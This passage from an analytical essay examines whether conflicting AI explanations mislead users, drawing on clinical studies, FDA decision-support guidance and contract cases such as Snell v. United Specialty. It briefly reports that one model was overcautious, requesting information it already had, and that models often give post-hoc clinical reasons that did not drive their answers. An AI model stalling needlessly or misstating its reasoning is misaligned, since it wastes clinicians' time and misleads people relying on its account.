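Li supports the first half of this with a theorem about explanations used to make predictions. Suppose that an explanation predicts about as well as the true model on familiar cases, so that their average losses (a measure of prediction error) differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose also that there is some group of cases on which the explanation is worse by at least $\delta$ on average. If a share $\lambda$ of new cases now comes from that group and the rest are like the old ones, then

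$$\text{extra loss from using the explanation} \ge \lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0.$$

With $\delta = 0.4$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the extra loss is at least 0.10. So an explanation that works well for a hospital's current patients could fail if the hospital starts admitting many more patients of the kind the explanation gets wrong.

Li's remedy uses three language model agents. One writes explanations, another makes predictions from them, and a third revises the instructions until the prediction error stabilizes. The system then combines the resulting explanations into a final one. Li reports that, in tests, the system predicted customer churn, patient survival and clicks on a live-streaming platform more accurately than competing methods. The pluralist view often lacks a practical test of whether an explanation is useful, and this approach provides one.

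But Li uses "faithful" to mean true to the relationships in the data, not to the model that made the decision. An explanation can meet that standard very well and still give the wrong reason for a lender's model refusing someone. The theorem also doesn't show that a set of explanations is safe, because combining them won't help if they are all wrong about the same group of patients.

The disagreement in Li's introductory example is also milder than the paper's title suggests. Li simulates 10,000 credit scores from a simple four-factor formula, then calculates SHAP scores for five accurate models. All five rank credit inquiries first and length of credit history second. They differ only on the order of delinquencies and credit utilization, whose true importance is almost equal, at 24 and 25.

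The pluralist view is most convincing when explanations offer alternatives. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been higher, and also if she had asked for a smaller amount. These explanations don't contradict each other, and together they give her a choice that neither would have given her alone. Bove and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which combining counterfactuals with a general ranking of the features helped people understand a system.

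### Conflict as a warning

A conflict might also be useful because it reveals a problem. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, endorses the view that disagreement gives insight into a model. Bove and colleagues describe auditors who used disagreement as a starting point for improving a classifier. Developers can use a conflict this way because they can then test the model. A doctor or loan officer is more likely to want to know whether a conflict raises the chance that the answer is wrong.

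A model's answer is less reliable when its attempts at a question disagree. In *NoisyCoconut* (2026), error rates were typically between 40% and 70% when a model's reasoning paths showed little agreement, and generally below 15% when they all agreed. The pattern held for five models on three benchmarks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports a similar warning sign: a model's answer is more likely to be wrong if a second model assigns it a low probability.

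These results concern how reliably models settle on an answer. It is less clear whether conflicting reasons for the *same* answer matter. The method in *Cycles of Thought* (2024) samples many explanations, gives more weight to those logically consistent with the question, and calculates how strongly they support each answer. Two very different explanations of the same answer can therefore both increase confidence in it. Their conflict lowers confidence only if they favour different answers.

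In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) looked at reasons and decisions separately. They set up five agents from one language model, each told to take a particular perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The agents decided whether to keep or remove each of 600 items from a collection of possible hate speech. Wawer and Chudziak then checked how much human annotators had disagreed about the same items, on a scale from 0 to 1.

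| Agents' decisions | Agents' reasons | Items | Mean human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 118 | 0.351 |
| Agree | Similar | 24 | 0.638 |
| Disagree | Different | 382 | 0.751 |
| Disagree | Similar | 76 | 0.782 |

People disagreed least about the items on which the agents reached the same decision for different reasons. Wawer and Chudziak take this as a sign of robustness, since several independent arguments support the decision. This is the opposite of what we would expect if different explanations were a warning sign. However, only 24 items had similar reasons and the same decision, the agents' instructions made different reasons likely, and human disagreement isn't the same as error.

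The study also tested whether the most contested items could be flagged from differences in the agents' reasons, without using their decisions. This method achieved an F1 score of 0.503 (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of contested items found). Flagging every item would have scored about 0.500, because about a third of them counted as contested. Differences in reasoning were therefore almost useless on their own for flagging contested items. Adding the agents' decisions raised the score to 0.548.

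In Brunet and colleagues' credit and insurance data, uncertainty about the prediction was also often only weakly related to uncertainty about the explanation. So there is good evidence that conflicting answers are a sign of error, but very little that conflicting explanations are when the answer stays the same.

### Does agreement show that an explanation is true?

Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* that consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound answer. A model can repeat the same false statement every time, so people who find agreement reassuring may be misled. Conflict doesn't always indicate an error either. If someone asks a model twice for a lunch recipe, it may describe a tomato soup and then a quinoa salad, with steps that contradict each other even though neither recipe is wrong.

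Consistency is still useful evidence when a question has only one right answer. Valentin and colleagues tested this with a small model, Mistral-7B, on the factual questions in TriviaQA. Accepting every answer would have been correct 69% of the time. Comparing each answer with ten others from the same model to decide whether to accept it was correct 80% of the time, more than any other single method.

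Two explanations may agree only because one influenced the other. *Why2Speak* (2026) illustrates this with probes, which are small classifiers used to look for information in a model's internal activity. A probe applied at the end of the chain of thought may match the written explanation only because it is picking up words the model has already produced. Before the reasoning begins, the model's internal activity may contain little trace of that explanation. A match at the end therefore doesn't show that the stated reasons led to the decision.

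A correct answer does not show that its explanation is true. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) corrupted the explanation given with an answer, then asked a verifier to give the final answer and to judge whether the evidence supported the whole output. The verifier could often still give the right answer because it could find it in the evidence. But its judgement of support could change, which was reasonable because the output now contained a false claim. A reviewer who checks only the answer would miss that claim.

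### The clinical test

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested these inferences by giving six models 150 questions from MedQA-USMLE, a collection based on the American medical licensing exam. Each question described a patient and offered five answers. The models had to write out their reasoning, name three to five clinical concepts behind it, choose an answer and state their confidence. Two of the models, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, specialise in medicine, and a third, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, specialises in step-by-step reasoning. None of the six is among the strongest models of 2026.

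The study used three main measures:

- **Stability.** Each model answered every question ten times, with some randomness. A program converted the reasoning texts into lists of numbers and calculated the average similarity of all 45 pairs.
- **Causal faithfulness.** The researchers deleted each cited concept from the question in turn and asked again. The score is the share of deletions that changed the answer.
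- **Robustness.** GPT-4o-mini wrote three paraphrases of each question, and the score is the share that left the answer unchanged.

One question concerned a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the cleft palate and other facial features did not. Three of the five deletions changed the answer, so the causal score was 0.60.

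Only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test, ranging from 19% for symptoms to 32% for anatomical findings. Surprisingly, causal scores were lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). All six models showed this difference, although it was not statistically significant for OpenBioLLM. Models that gave the same answer more consistently also tended to have lower causal scores, with a correlation of −0.47. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible clinical reasons afterwards.

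A simpler possibility is that an answer may change by chance, rather than because the deleted concept mattered. The study describes no control in which a model answers the original question again, but its other measures give a rough idea of how often answers change by chance. In the table below, the percentages for an unchanged question and for a paraphrase are 100% minus the study's consistency and robustness scores, respectively.

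| Model | Correct answers | Stability of reasoning | Answer differs from the usual one, question unchanged | Answer changes after a paraphrase | Answer changes after deleting a cited concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 0.89 | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 0.83 | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 82% | 0.66 | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 0.88 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
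| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 0.84 | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 0.79 | 27% | 51% | 28% |

OpenBioLLM departed from its usual answer 27% of the time when the question was unchanged and 28% of the time when a cited concept was deleted, so its causal score could be almost entirely noise. For three of the six models, a paraphrase meant to preserve every clinical detail changed the answer about as often as deleting a cited concept did, or more often. Some paraphrases may have accidentally altered a detail, but the comparison still gives reason to doubt the scores.

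In the worked example, two of the three "causal" concepts are DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, but it is unclear what the researchers deleted from the question to test them. The printed case doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome, and hypoparathyroidism appears only as one of the possible answers ("low PTH").

Chance could also explain why wrong answers scored higher. A model that is unsure of its answer is more likely to be wrong and more likely to change its answer whatever the researchers delete. Correct answers may rest on several clues, so the model can lose one and still reach the diagnosis. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that leftover clues can distort the score. Their shortcut explanation may still be right, but this experiment can't distinguish it from the alternative.

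Comparing models with each other doesn't depend on deletions. Two models chose the same answer 81% of the time on average, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Two lists of five that share one concept overlap by 11%, so a typical pair shared less than one concept in five. MiniMax and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers, with an overlap of 9.3%.

Some of this disagreement may be a matter of wording, because the study describes no step that would treat "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as the same concept. Even repeated runs of a single model overlapped by at most about 14%, although their reasoning texts were very similar by the stability measure. The true overlap between models is probably higher than 8.8%, but we can't tell how much higher. Bolla and colleagues recommend comparing reasons as well as answers when using one model to check another. That's sensible, though models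 that learned from the same textbooks could agree on plausible reasons that neither used to reach its answer.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 probably cited at least some concepts that influenced its answers. Deleting a cited concept changed its answer 33% of the time, compared with 14% for a paraphrase, though two-thirds of the deletions made no difference. DeepSeek-R1 also had the least stable explanations of the six models (0.66 in one of the study's tables and 0.59 in another). MiniMax had some of the most stable explanations, yet deleting its cited concepts had no more effect than a paraphrase. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but in this study stable explanations were not always faithful.

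### Observations that would separate the views

Researchers could test whether disagreement is dangerous by taking outputs with two conflicting explanations and showing each participant one of them at random. The danger would be real if these participants made worse decisions than people who saw only the output, for instance by accepting more wrong diagnoses or giving applicants advice that didn't change the decision on their application. A comparison with explanations that nothing contradicted would also help, because if those did as much harm, the problem would be explanations in general.

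By contrast, if the case for many explanations is right, people who see both explanations should be better at predicting how the model would respond to an altered case than people who see only one. If they do no better, or do worse because the two versions confuse them, the extra explanation isn't helping them understand the model.

Both predictions could be right, since two explanations might help a patient reader and mislead a hurried one.

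To test whether conflicting explanations are a warning sign, researchers would take cases in which the model gives the same answer on every run, separate those with conflicting explanations from those with matching ones, and compare error rates at the same level of stated confidence. If the answers with conflicting explanations are wrong more often, the conflict is a useful reason to double-check. If the error rates are equal, a doctor who rejects a diagnosis because the model's reasons for it keep changing is as likely to reject a correct diagnosis as a wrong one.

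## How could conflicting explanations mislead a clinical diagnosis?

A correct diagnosis can still leave a doctor unsure which treatment to choose, because one condition may have several causes that need different treatments. If she relies on a model's explanation for the cause and the explanation is false, she may choose the wrong treatment even though the model's diagnosis was correct.

### An illustrative case

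In an invented example, a 61-year-old woman has taken the steroid prednisone for five weeks to control a lung disease. She is thirsty and tired, and two blood tests show high glucose. Her doctor enters the notes into a language model, which correctly suggests diabetes.

The model's explanation is that her weight, family history and a high glucose reading last year point to type 2 diabetes that began before she started prednisone. The doctor runs the same notes again and gets the same diagnosis, but the explanation is now that her glucose was normal until she started prednisone, and the drug has raised it.

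The answer hasn't changed, since "diabetes" can cover both conditions, but the explanations make incompatible claims about her glucose before the prednisone. Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* that high glucose after steroid use probably comes from the drug, while the same reading before any steroids may be an early sign of type 2 diabetes.

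The first explanation suggests long-term treatment and checks for complications such as eye damage. The second suggests asking the lung specialist whether the prednisone dose can come down, controlling her glucose in the meantime, and testing again after the course ends.

If the doctor sees only the first explanation but prednisone is the cause, she might prescribe insulin with no plan to reduce it. When the prednisone course ends and the patient's glucose falls, the same insulin dose could push it dangerously low. If the doctor sees only the second explanation but the patient has type 2 diabetes, she may wait for the course to end, and the disease could go untreated for years unless someone remembers to test again. She might also stop the prednisone at once, which is dangerous after several weeks of use because the body has cut back its own steroid production. An evaluation that scored only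 the diagnosis would count all of these cases as successes.

A doctor who sees both explanations may be better off than one who sees only one. She can see from the conflict that she should check last year's glucose result, which is probably in the patient's file. If it was high, prednisone can't be the whole cause, although it may have made existing diabetes worse.

The patient's file doesn't show which findings drove the model's answer, but the clinician doesn't need to know that to treat the patient. Even an explanation that is faithful to the model could mislead her, because the model may have relied on the prednisone even though the patient already had high glucose before taking it.

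### Conflicting rankings from a diabetes model

Similar conflicts appear in models that predict disease from tables of data. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, built a model from 353,680 American records and ranked its 12 inputs using SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values among patients and measures how much worse the model performs.

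| Input | SHAP rank | LIME rank | Permutation rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Eating vegetables | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Heart disease | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Smoking | 8 | 7 | 7 |

SHAP ranks high blood pressure as the most important input, while permutation importance ranks it as the least important. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the high SHAP rank to the effect of high blood pressure combined with high cholesterol. The input's permutation importance is low because the model can get much of the same information from related inputs. Permutation importance also describes the model's behaviour across all patients, not in one case. Both rankings can be correct, as can the opposite scores for "not" in "not bad".

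The paper warns that a screening system reporting only permutation importance would give blood pressure monitoring too low a priority. That is possible, but the study didn't test it on clinicians, who have many other reasons to measure blood pressure.

A more troubling example is that HbA1c, a blood test doctors use to diagnose diabetes, had almost no permutation importance. About 72% of the training records came from a telephone survey that collected no blood samples. The researchers filled in the same typical HbA1c value for all of these records, and shuffling identical values changes nothing. The low score accurately describes this model, but a doctor who took it as a fact about diabetes would conclude that a standard test for the disease hardly matters.

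The study is weak evidence of how strongly explanation methods disagree in general. Its introduction gives 0.1086 as the highest rank correlation between any two methods, but its abstract, results and conclusion give 0.24 for SHAP and LIME, 0.15 for permutation importance and LIME, and −0.46 for SHAP and permutation importance. None of these correlations is statistically significant, because with only 12 inputs a correlation would have to be above 0.576 or below −0.576. The p-values are also inconsistent, because the correlation of 0.24 has a higher p-value than the correlation of 0.15, which is impossible when both come from the same number of inputs. Kishore and Navaneethan call the result preliminary.

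They propose showing doctors the SHAP and permutation results together, with a flag on any input whose two ranks differ by more than three places. By their count, this rule would flag 10 of the 12 inputs for every patient without blood results, and about 72% of patients have none. They suggest a message describing high blood pressure as "unusually important for this patient", which can't be true if most patients get the same message. Flags this common wouldn't help a doctor decide whose diagnosis to check.

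### What studies of language models compare

Few studies directly compare language models' clinical explanations. Bolla and colleagues did so and found that models choosing the same answer cited largely different findings. Other studies mostly compare answers, or score the quality of explanations without checking whether they conflict.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, studied what models do when a patient's record is incomplete. They showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence in each of 50 synthetic cases, for a total of 200 situations. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or hand the case to a clinician. The researchers did not tell the models how much evidence was missing.

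Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra chose different actions in 33.5% of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B differed from Gemini in 50.5% and from GPT in 61.5%. All three chose the same action in only 63 situations. The woman on prednisone could therefore get an immediate diabetes diagnosis from one model and a question about when she started the drug from another.

This is answer disagreement, where the answer is the choice of action. It doesn't show whether the models would explain the same diagnosis differently, or which model behaved best, because the cases come with a correct diagnosis but no correct action. Qwen was clearly too cautious in one respect, since it asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all the information. Some of the difference between models may also come from their settings, because Yang and Wu turned GPT's reasoning off but left the other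 two models at their default reasoning settings.

They also tested whether Qwen's questions helped. In 105 situations, they gave Qwen either the answer to a question it had chosen from a list or the answer to a random question from the same list. It then gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after its own question and 57% after a random one, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Those diagnoses were correct about equally often (65% and 67%), so a model's readiness to diagnose after asking a sensible question is not good evidence that the answer settled the diagnosis.

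*Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same 180 short cases in English and in French. Two physicians scored each response out of 18, with 15 points for the reasoning and 3 for the final diagnosis. Four models scored higher in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points on average. The fifth, OpenAI's o3, showed no overall difference.

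Only one model, Llama-3.1-405B, differed between languages in the accuracy of its final diagnoses. For the other three models with a gap in reasoning quality, language had no detectable effect on accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama also mentioned the relevant alternative diagnoses in about 13 or 14 more cases per hundred when working in English. Omitting alternatives could matter for the woman on prednisone, because a doctor who reads only about type 2 diabetes may not think of the drug as a possible cause.

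The two physicians agreed little more than chance would predict on whether a response had covered the alternatives (average kappa 0.12), so that result is uncertain. The scores also measure quality rather than consistency, so an English and a French explanation could both score 15 and contradict each other, or score differently and be compatible. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may show a smaller gap.

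### When doctors disagree and the model doesn't

Doctors also disagree with each other, sometimes for good reasons. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' judgements of AI responses to health questions. Each case paired a response with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged whether the response met it. They disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

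This does not show that doctors disagree less than Yang and Wu's models, because the physicians were grading a response as acceptable or not, while the models were choosing among three actions for a patient. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a study of actual diagnosis, in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75% concordance overall but only 48% for borderline abnormalities.

Missing context or ambiguous wording in a HealthBench question raised the odds of disagreement by a factor of about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. If the same holds for diagnosis, finding the missing glucose result would do more to help doctors agree than debating the case without it. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest depended on the individual case in ways that couldn't be predicted from the factors studied.

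Doctors who have the same facts sometimes still disagree because they weigh a patient's interests differently. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each. In one, the choice is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient go home. Twenty-five American physicians chose an option in every case, and 12 language models answered each case ten times.

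In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of the physicians' votes. But a typical model made the same choice at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and its choices were no more likely to vary when the physicians were split. Without the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options.

This consistency can hide a real dispute from a patient. Suppose that 55% of doctors favour one option and 45% the other. A patient who consults three doctors at random has a

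$$1 - 0.55^3 - 0.45^3 \approx 0.74$$

chance of hearing both recommendations. A patient who asks one of these models three times will usually hear the same recommendation each time, and may take the repetition as a sign that the matter is settled. If a whole hospital uses that model, its doctors may all receive the same advice, and even a second opinion from a colleague may not reveal the dispute.

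The models' explanations presented both sides. On average, they mentioned 86% of the relevant values, such as respecting the patient's wishes or avoiding harm, with the two options counted equally. A careful reader could therefore see that the decision involved a trade-off. But an explanation can list the arguments for both options without showing that almost half of doctors would choose the option the model didn't.

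The choice of model also matters. Chandak and colleagues estimated that respect for patients' wishes carried about 44% of the weight in the physicians' decisions, among the four values they studied. For four of the models, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, the estimate was between 6% and 13%. These weights are uncertain because they depend on how the researchers labelled the options. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The finding that models repeat their choices doesn't depend on those labels.

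Repetition is acceptable when the question has a factual answer, such as whether the patient's glucose was high before the prednisone. In a dilemma about values, a doctor or patient may need to know about the disagreement.

### Whether explanations expose a faulty model

People often argue that explanations let doctors catch a model relying on the wrong evidence. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the clinical reasons for explaining AI systems. An important earlier test of the idea gave a discouraging result.

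*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised study of hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. According to The Hospitalist, 226 participants saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

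Clinicians in one study had a baseline diagnostic accuracy of 73%, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. Predictions from a systematically biased model made their diagnoses considerably less accurate. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted the irrelevant features this model was using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations still did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

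Perhaps they didn't notice that the highlighted areas were irrelevant, or noticed but didn't realise what this implied about the prediction. Either way, the result counts against assuming that clinicians will reject a prediction when its explanation is bad. The study didn't give them two competing explanations of a prediction, so it doesn't show how they would respond to a conflict. The system also read images and explained its predictions with highlights, whereas a written contradiction about when a patient's glucose rose might be easier to spot.

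More recent trials have studied language models. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI assistance changes physicians' decisions and introduces bias, not how physicians handle conflicting explanations. No published trial appears to have shown clinicians two conflicting explanations of the same language model output and measured the effect on their diagnoses or treatment.

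### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to review

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final guidance on the subject. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the version issued on 29 January, lists four conditions that the software must meet:

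1. It doesn't process medical images or certain signals from medical equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

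The X-ray system that Jabbour and colleagues tested would fail the first condition, so it would remain a regulated device. The assistant in the prednisone case might qualify for the exemption, because the guidance treats a single glucose test as medical information. Continuous glucose monitor readings would count as a pattern, so software that analysed them would remain a device.

The fourth condition bears on explanations. According to Frier Levitt, a law firm, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should give the clinician relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown.

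A doctor could not learn from any of these items that a second run gives a different explanation. Most of the items are the same for every patient. The statement of what is unknown could be more useful, for example if it included the fact that the model had no glucose result from before the patient started prednisone.

The standard still makes sense if its purpose is to let the doctor check the medical case for a recommendation. If she looks up last year's glucose result and judges for herself, the model's choice of explanation matters little. The risk is that she reads a convincing explanation and treats that as her review. The explanation may cite real findings from the patient's file and support the diagnosis well, yet leave out the prednisone.

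Time pressure makes this more likely. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's analysis, reports the FDA's view that software for time-critical decisions might not allow an independent review. The FDA hasn't said clearly which decisions count as time-critical, and Covington also criticises the guidance for not addressing AI. Even if the software meets all four conditions, a doctor in a busy clinic may have time to read the model's explanation but not to search for an old glucose result.

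## How could conflicting explanations mislead the reading of a contract?

The doctor in the prednisone case could settle much of the conflict by looking up an old test result. Someone reading a contract often has nothing similar to look up, because the dispute is about what the words require, and good lawyers can argue for more than one answer.

Unlike a clinical explanation, a legal one has to justify a reading by showing that the words, the rest of the contract and the law support it. Lawyers can assess such an explanation, including a judge's, without knowing how its author arrived at the reading. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, admitted in one insurance case that photographs of the building work had affected his thinking, though he couldn't say why. The judgment he joined rests on an application form, so it isn't unsound just because the photographs influenced him.

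A language model's explanation of a clause can therefore be legally correct even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters more when a firm wants to know how the model will read the next contract. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, quotes an earlier finding by Noam Kolt that GPT-3's performance depended heavily on the wording of the question and not at all on the language of the contracts. Such a model might quote a clause that does support its answer, but a firm that ran it on a thousand differently worded contracts would be wrong to expect the answers to depend on each contract's wording. GPT-3 is now very old, and this failure may be rarer in current models.

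### One clause and the grounds for reading it

Newsom's case concerned James Snell, an Alabama landscaper who sank a trampoline into a client's backyard. He dug a pit, installed drainage, built retaining walls with a wooden cap, and assembled the trampoline. A few years later a man sued him, alleging that his daughter had fallen off the trampoline and hit her face on the wood. Snell's liability policy covered an injury only if it arose from a listed operation. The only one listed was "Insured performs landscaping", and the policy didn't define "landscaping". The insurer refused to defend him, arguing that assembling and installing a trampoline isn't landscaping.

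Lawyers can argue about a clause like this on several grounds. One is the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The dictionaries Newsom consulted didn't settle that, since Webster's defines it by changes to the plant cover, while Oxford includes changing the contours of the land and adding ornamental features. Another is context, meaning the rest of the contract. A lawyer might also argue from purpose that an insurer pricing the risks of lawns and hedges didn't intend to cover play equipment. Trade usage would help Snell if landscapers regularly install sunken trampolines. Courts also often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, which in insurance is usually the insurer.

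The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* on the basis of Snell's insurance application (Branch, 2024). He had ticked "No" when asked whether he did "any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection", and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. The court held that this answer defeated his claim even if "landscaping" was ambiguous and was read in his favour. The insurer's refusal letter hadn't relied on the application, although the policy allowed the insurer to raise further reasons later. The insurer and the court therefore both rejected the claim, but for different reasons.

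### The same answer with different advice

Suppose Snell had given a language model the policy and the application, asked twice whether he was covered, and been told no both times. The two explanations could still contradict each other about the meaning of "landscaping". One might be that the word plainly excludes building play equipment. The other might be that it plainly includes it, because the work reshaped the yard, but that his "No" on the application removes the coverage.

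The contradiction makes no difference to this claim, which fails either way. It matters for Snell's next policy, and for other landscapers with the same clause:

| Client, after the same kind of accident | If "landscaping" excludes the work | If only the application excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Snell, on this claim | No coverage | No coverage |
| Snell, after ticking "Yes" on next year's application | No coverage unless the insurer lists the work | Coverage |
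| A landscaper whose application had no such question | No coverage | Coverage |

If Snell saw only the explanation based on the application, he might tick "Yes" next year, pay a higher premium and go on installing trampolines. The policy would still list only landscaping, so he would be uninsured for that work if "landscaping" excludes it. The explanation based on the word "landscaping" would have prompted him to ask the insurer to add trampolines to the listed operations. But the same explanation might lead a landscaper who was never asked about play equipment to drop a claim he could have won.

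Both explanations are also too confident. The trial court held that "landscaping" doesn't include installing a trampoline, but the appeals court said it didn't need to decide the question. Whichever explanation is right, a careful lawyer would tell Snell that his answer on the application defeats this claim, that the meaning of the word remains open to argument, and that he should get the work listed in writing.

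### The case for asking a model

Newsom agreed with the result in *Snell* but wrote separately to propose that judges consider language models as one aid to finding ordinary meaning, alongside dictionaries. He had asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. According to ChatGPT, it can be, because the work changes the visible features of an outdoor area for aesthetic or practical purposes. According to Bard, it would count under a broad definition covering any change to the visible features of the land, but not under a narrow one about planting and maintaining vegetation.

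Newsom printed both answers in full, so readers can see that the models differed in their reasons as well as their confidence. He had asked only about the word, without giving either model the policy or the application. ChatGPT's reason was respectable, but a policyholder who relied on it would have sued and lost. Bard's answer at least included a warning that the word could be read two ways. Newsom came to think it was better to ask the general question of what "landscaping" ordinarily means.

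Newsom returned to the subject when the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided *United States v. Deleon*, a criminal case about whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" them. He had noticed that Claude gave slightly different answers to the same question, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The length and examples varied, but all 30 answers centred on physical force or a tangible barrier. Newsom found this reassuring, and agreed with the answers that a threat alone isn't physical restraint in the ordinary sense.

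He still voted to uphold the longer sentence because he was bound by earlier decisions of his own court that had read the phrase more broadly. As in *Snell*, the outcome depended on something he left out of his question to the models. The thirty consistent explanations were good evidence about the phrase, but they would have misled a defendant who took them as a prediction of the result.

The fullest argument for using language models on contracts is Arbel and Hoffman (2024), in *Generative Interpretation*. One of their examples comes from Hurricane Katrina, after which policyholders and insurers fought over whether an exclusion for "flood" applied to water released by human negligence. A federal appeals court decided that it did, after consulting four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises. Arbel and Hoffman used ten embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a long list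 of numbers. They then measured the distance between the list for the exclusion, $a$, and the list for each phrase describing a possible cause of damage, $b$. Cosine distance, the measure they used, is usually defined as

$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

and is small when the two texts are closely related. They concluded that common sentences about floods don't distinguish between natural and human causes, which supports the court's reading. In their view this is cheap, replicable evidence, though a judge must still decide how close is close enough. They also found that results from this method were sensible but fragile, which is why they used ten models.

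The distance between two terms doesn't show why they are close. "Fire" was closer to the flood exclusion than "tears of joy" was, and Arbel and Hoffman suggest that this may be because fire is another commonly insured hazard. Two lawyers could therefore cite the same short distance, one claiming that the terms mean similar things and the other that they merely appear in the same insurance policies. Only the first explanation would help to show what the contract means.

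Hoffman has since said that they did this work "many generations ago" (American Arbitration Association, *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*). Many of the tests that critics rely on used models of about the same age.

### How much the wording of a question matters

Newsom thought language models were probably less open to manipulation than dictionaries, provided that judges disclose their questions and the answers. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier critiques that tested whether small changes to a question alter the answer. Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 rewordings of each of five questions that Arbel and Hoffman had used, and found that the answers varied considerably with the wording. Brandon Waldon and colleagues, working with two scenarios, showed that subtle edits could easily change a model's judgement.

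Purushothama and colleagues then ran a much larger test, using 138 short insurance disputes on which an earlier study had collected about 30 human judgements each. They asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered, wording the question in nine ways. Some changes were as small as replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes". In other versions, they asked whether the model disagreed that the person was covered, or offered lettered options. The verdict stayed the same under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

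That figure makes the models look worse than they may be in ordinary use. In one wording, the model has to say whether it disagrees that the person is *not* covered, which is hard for people too, according to the study. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four most disruptive wordings, the models were unanimous on only a third of items. A lawyer who wanted a particular answer could try several wordings and present only the one that produced it.

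GPT-4 also came closest to the human majority. With the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered" chosen to suit the human data, its probabilities matched the majority in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The other 14 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and many had little training beyond the initial stage of learning from text. The researchers chose such models to test the argument that reading vast amounts of text teaches a model how people use words. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how a current chatbot would perform.

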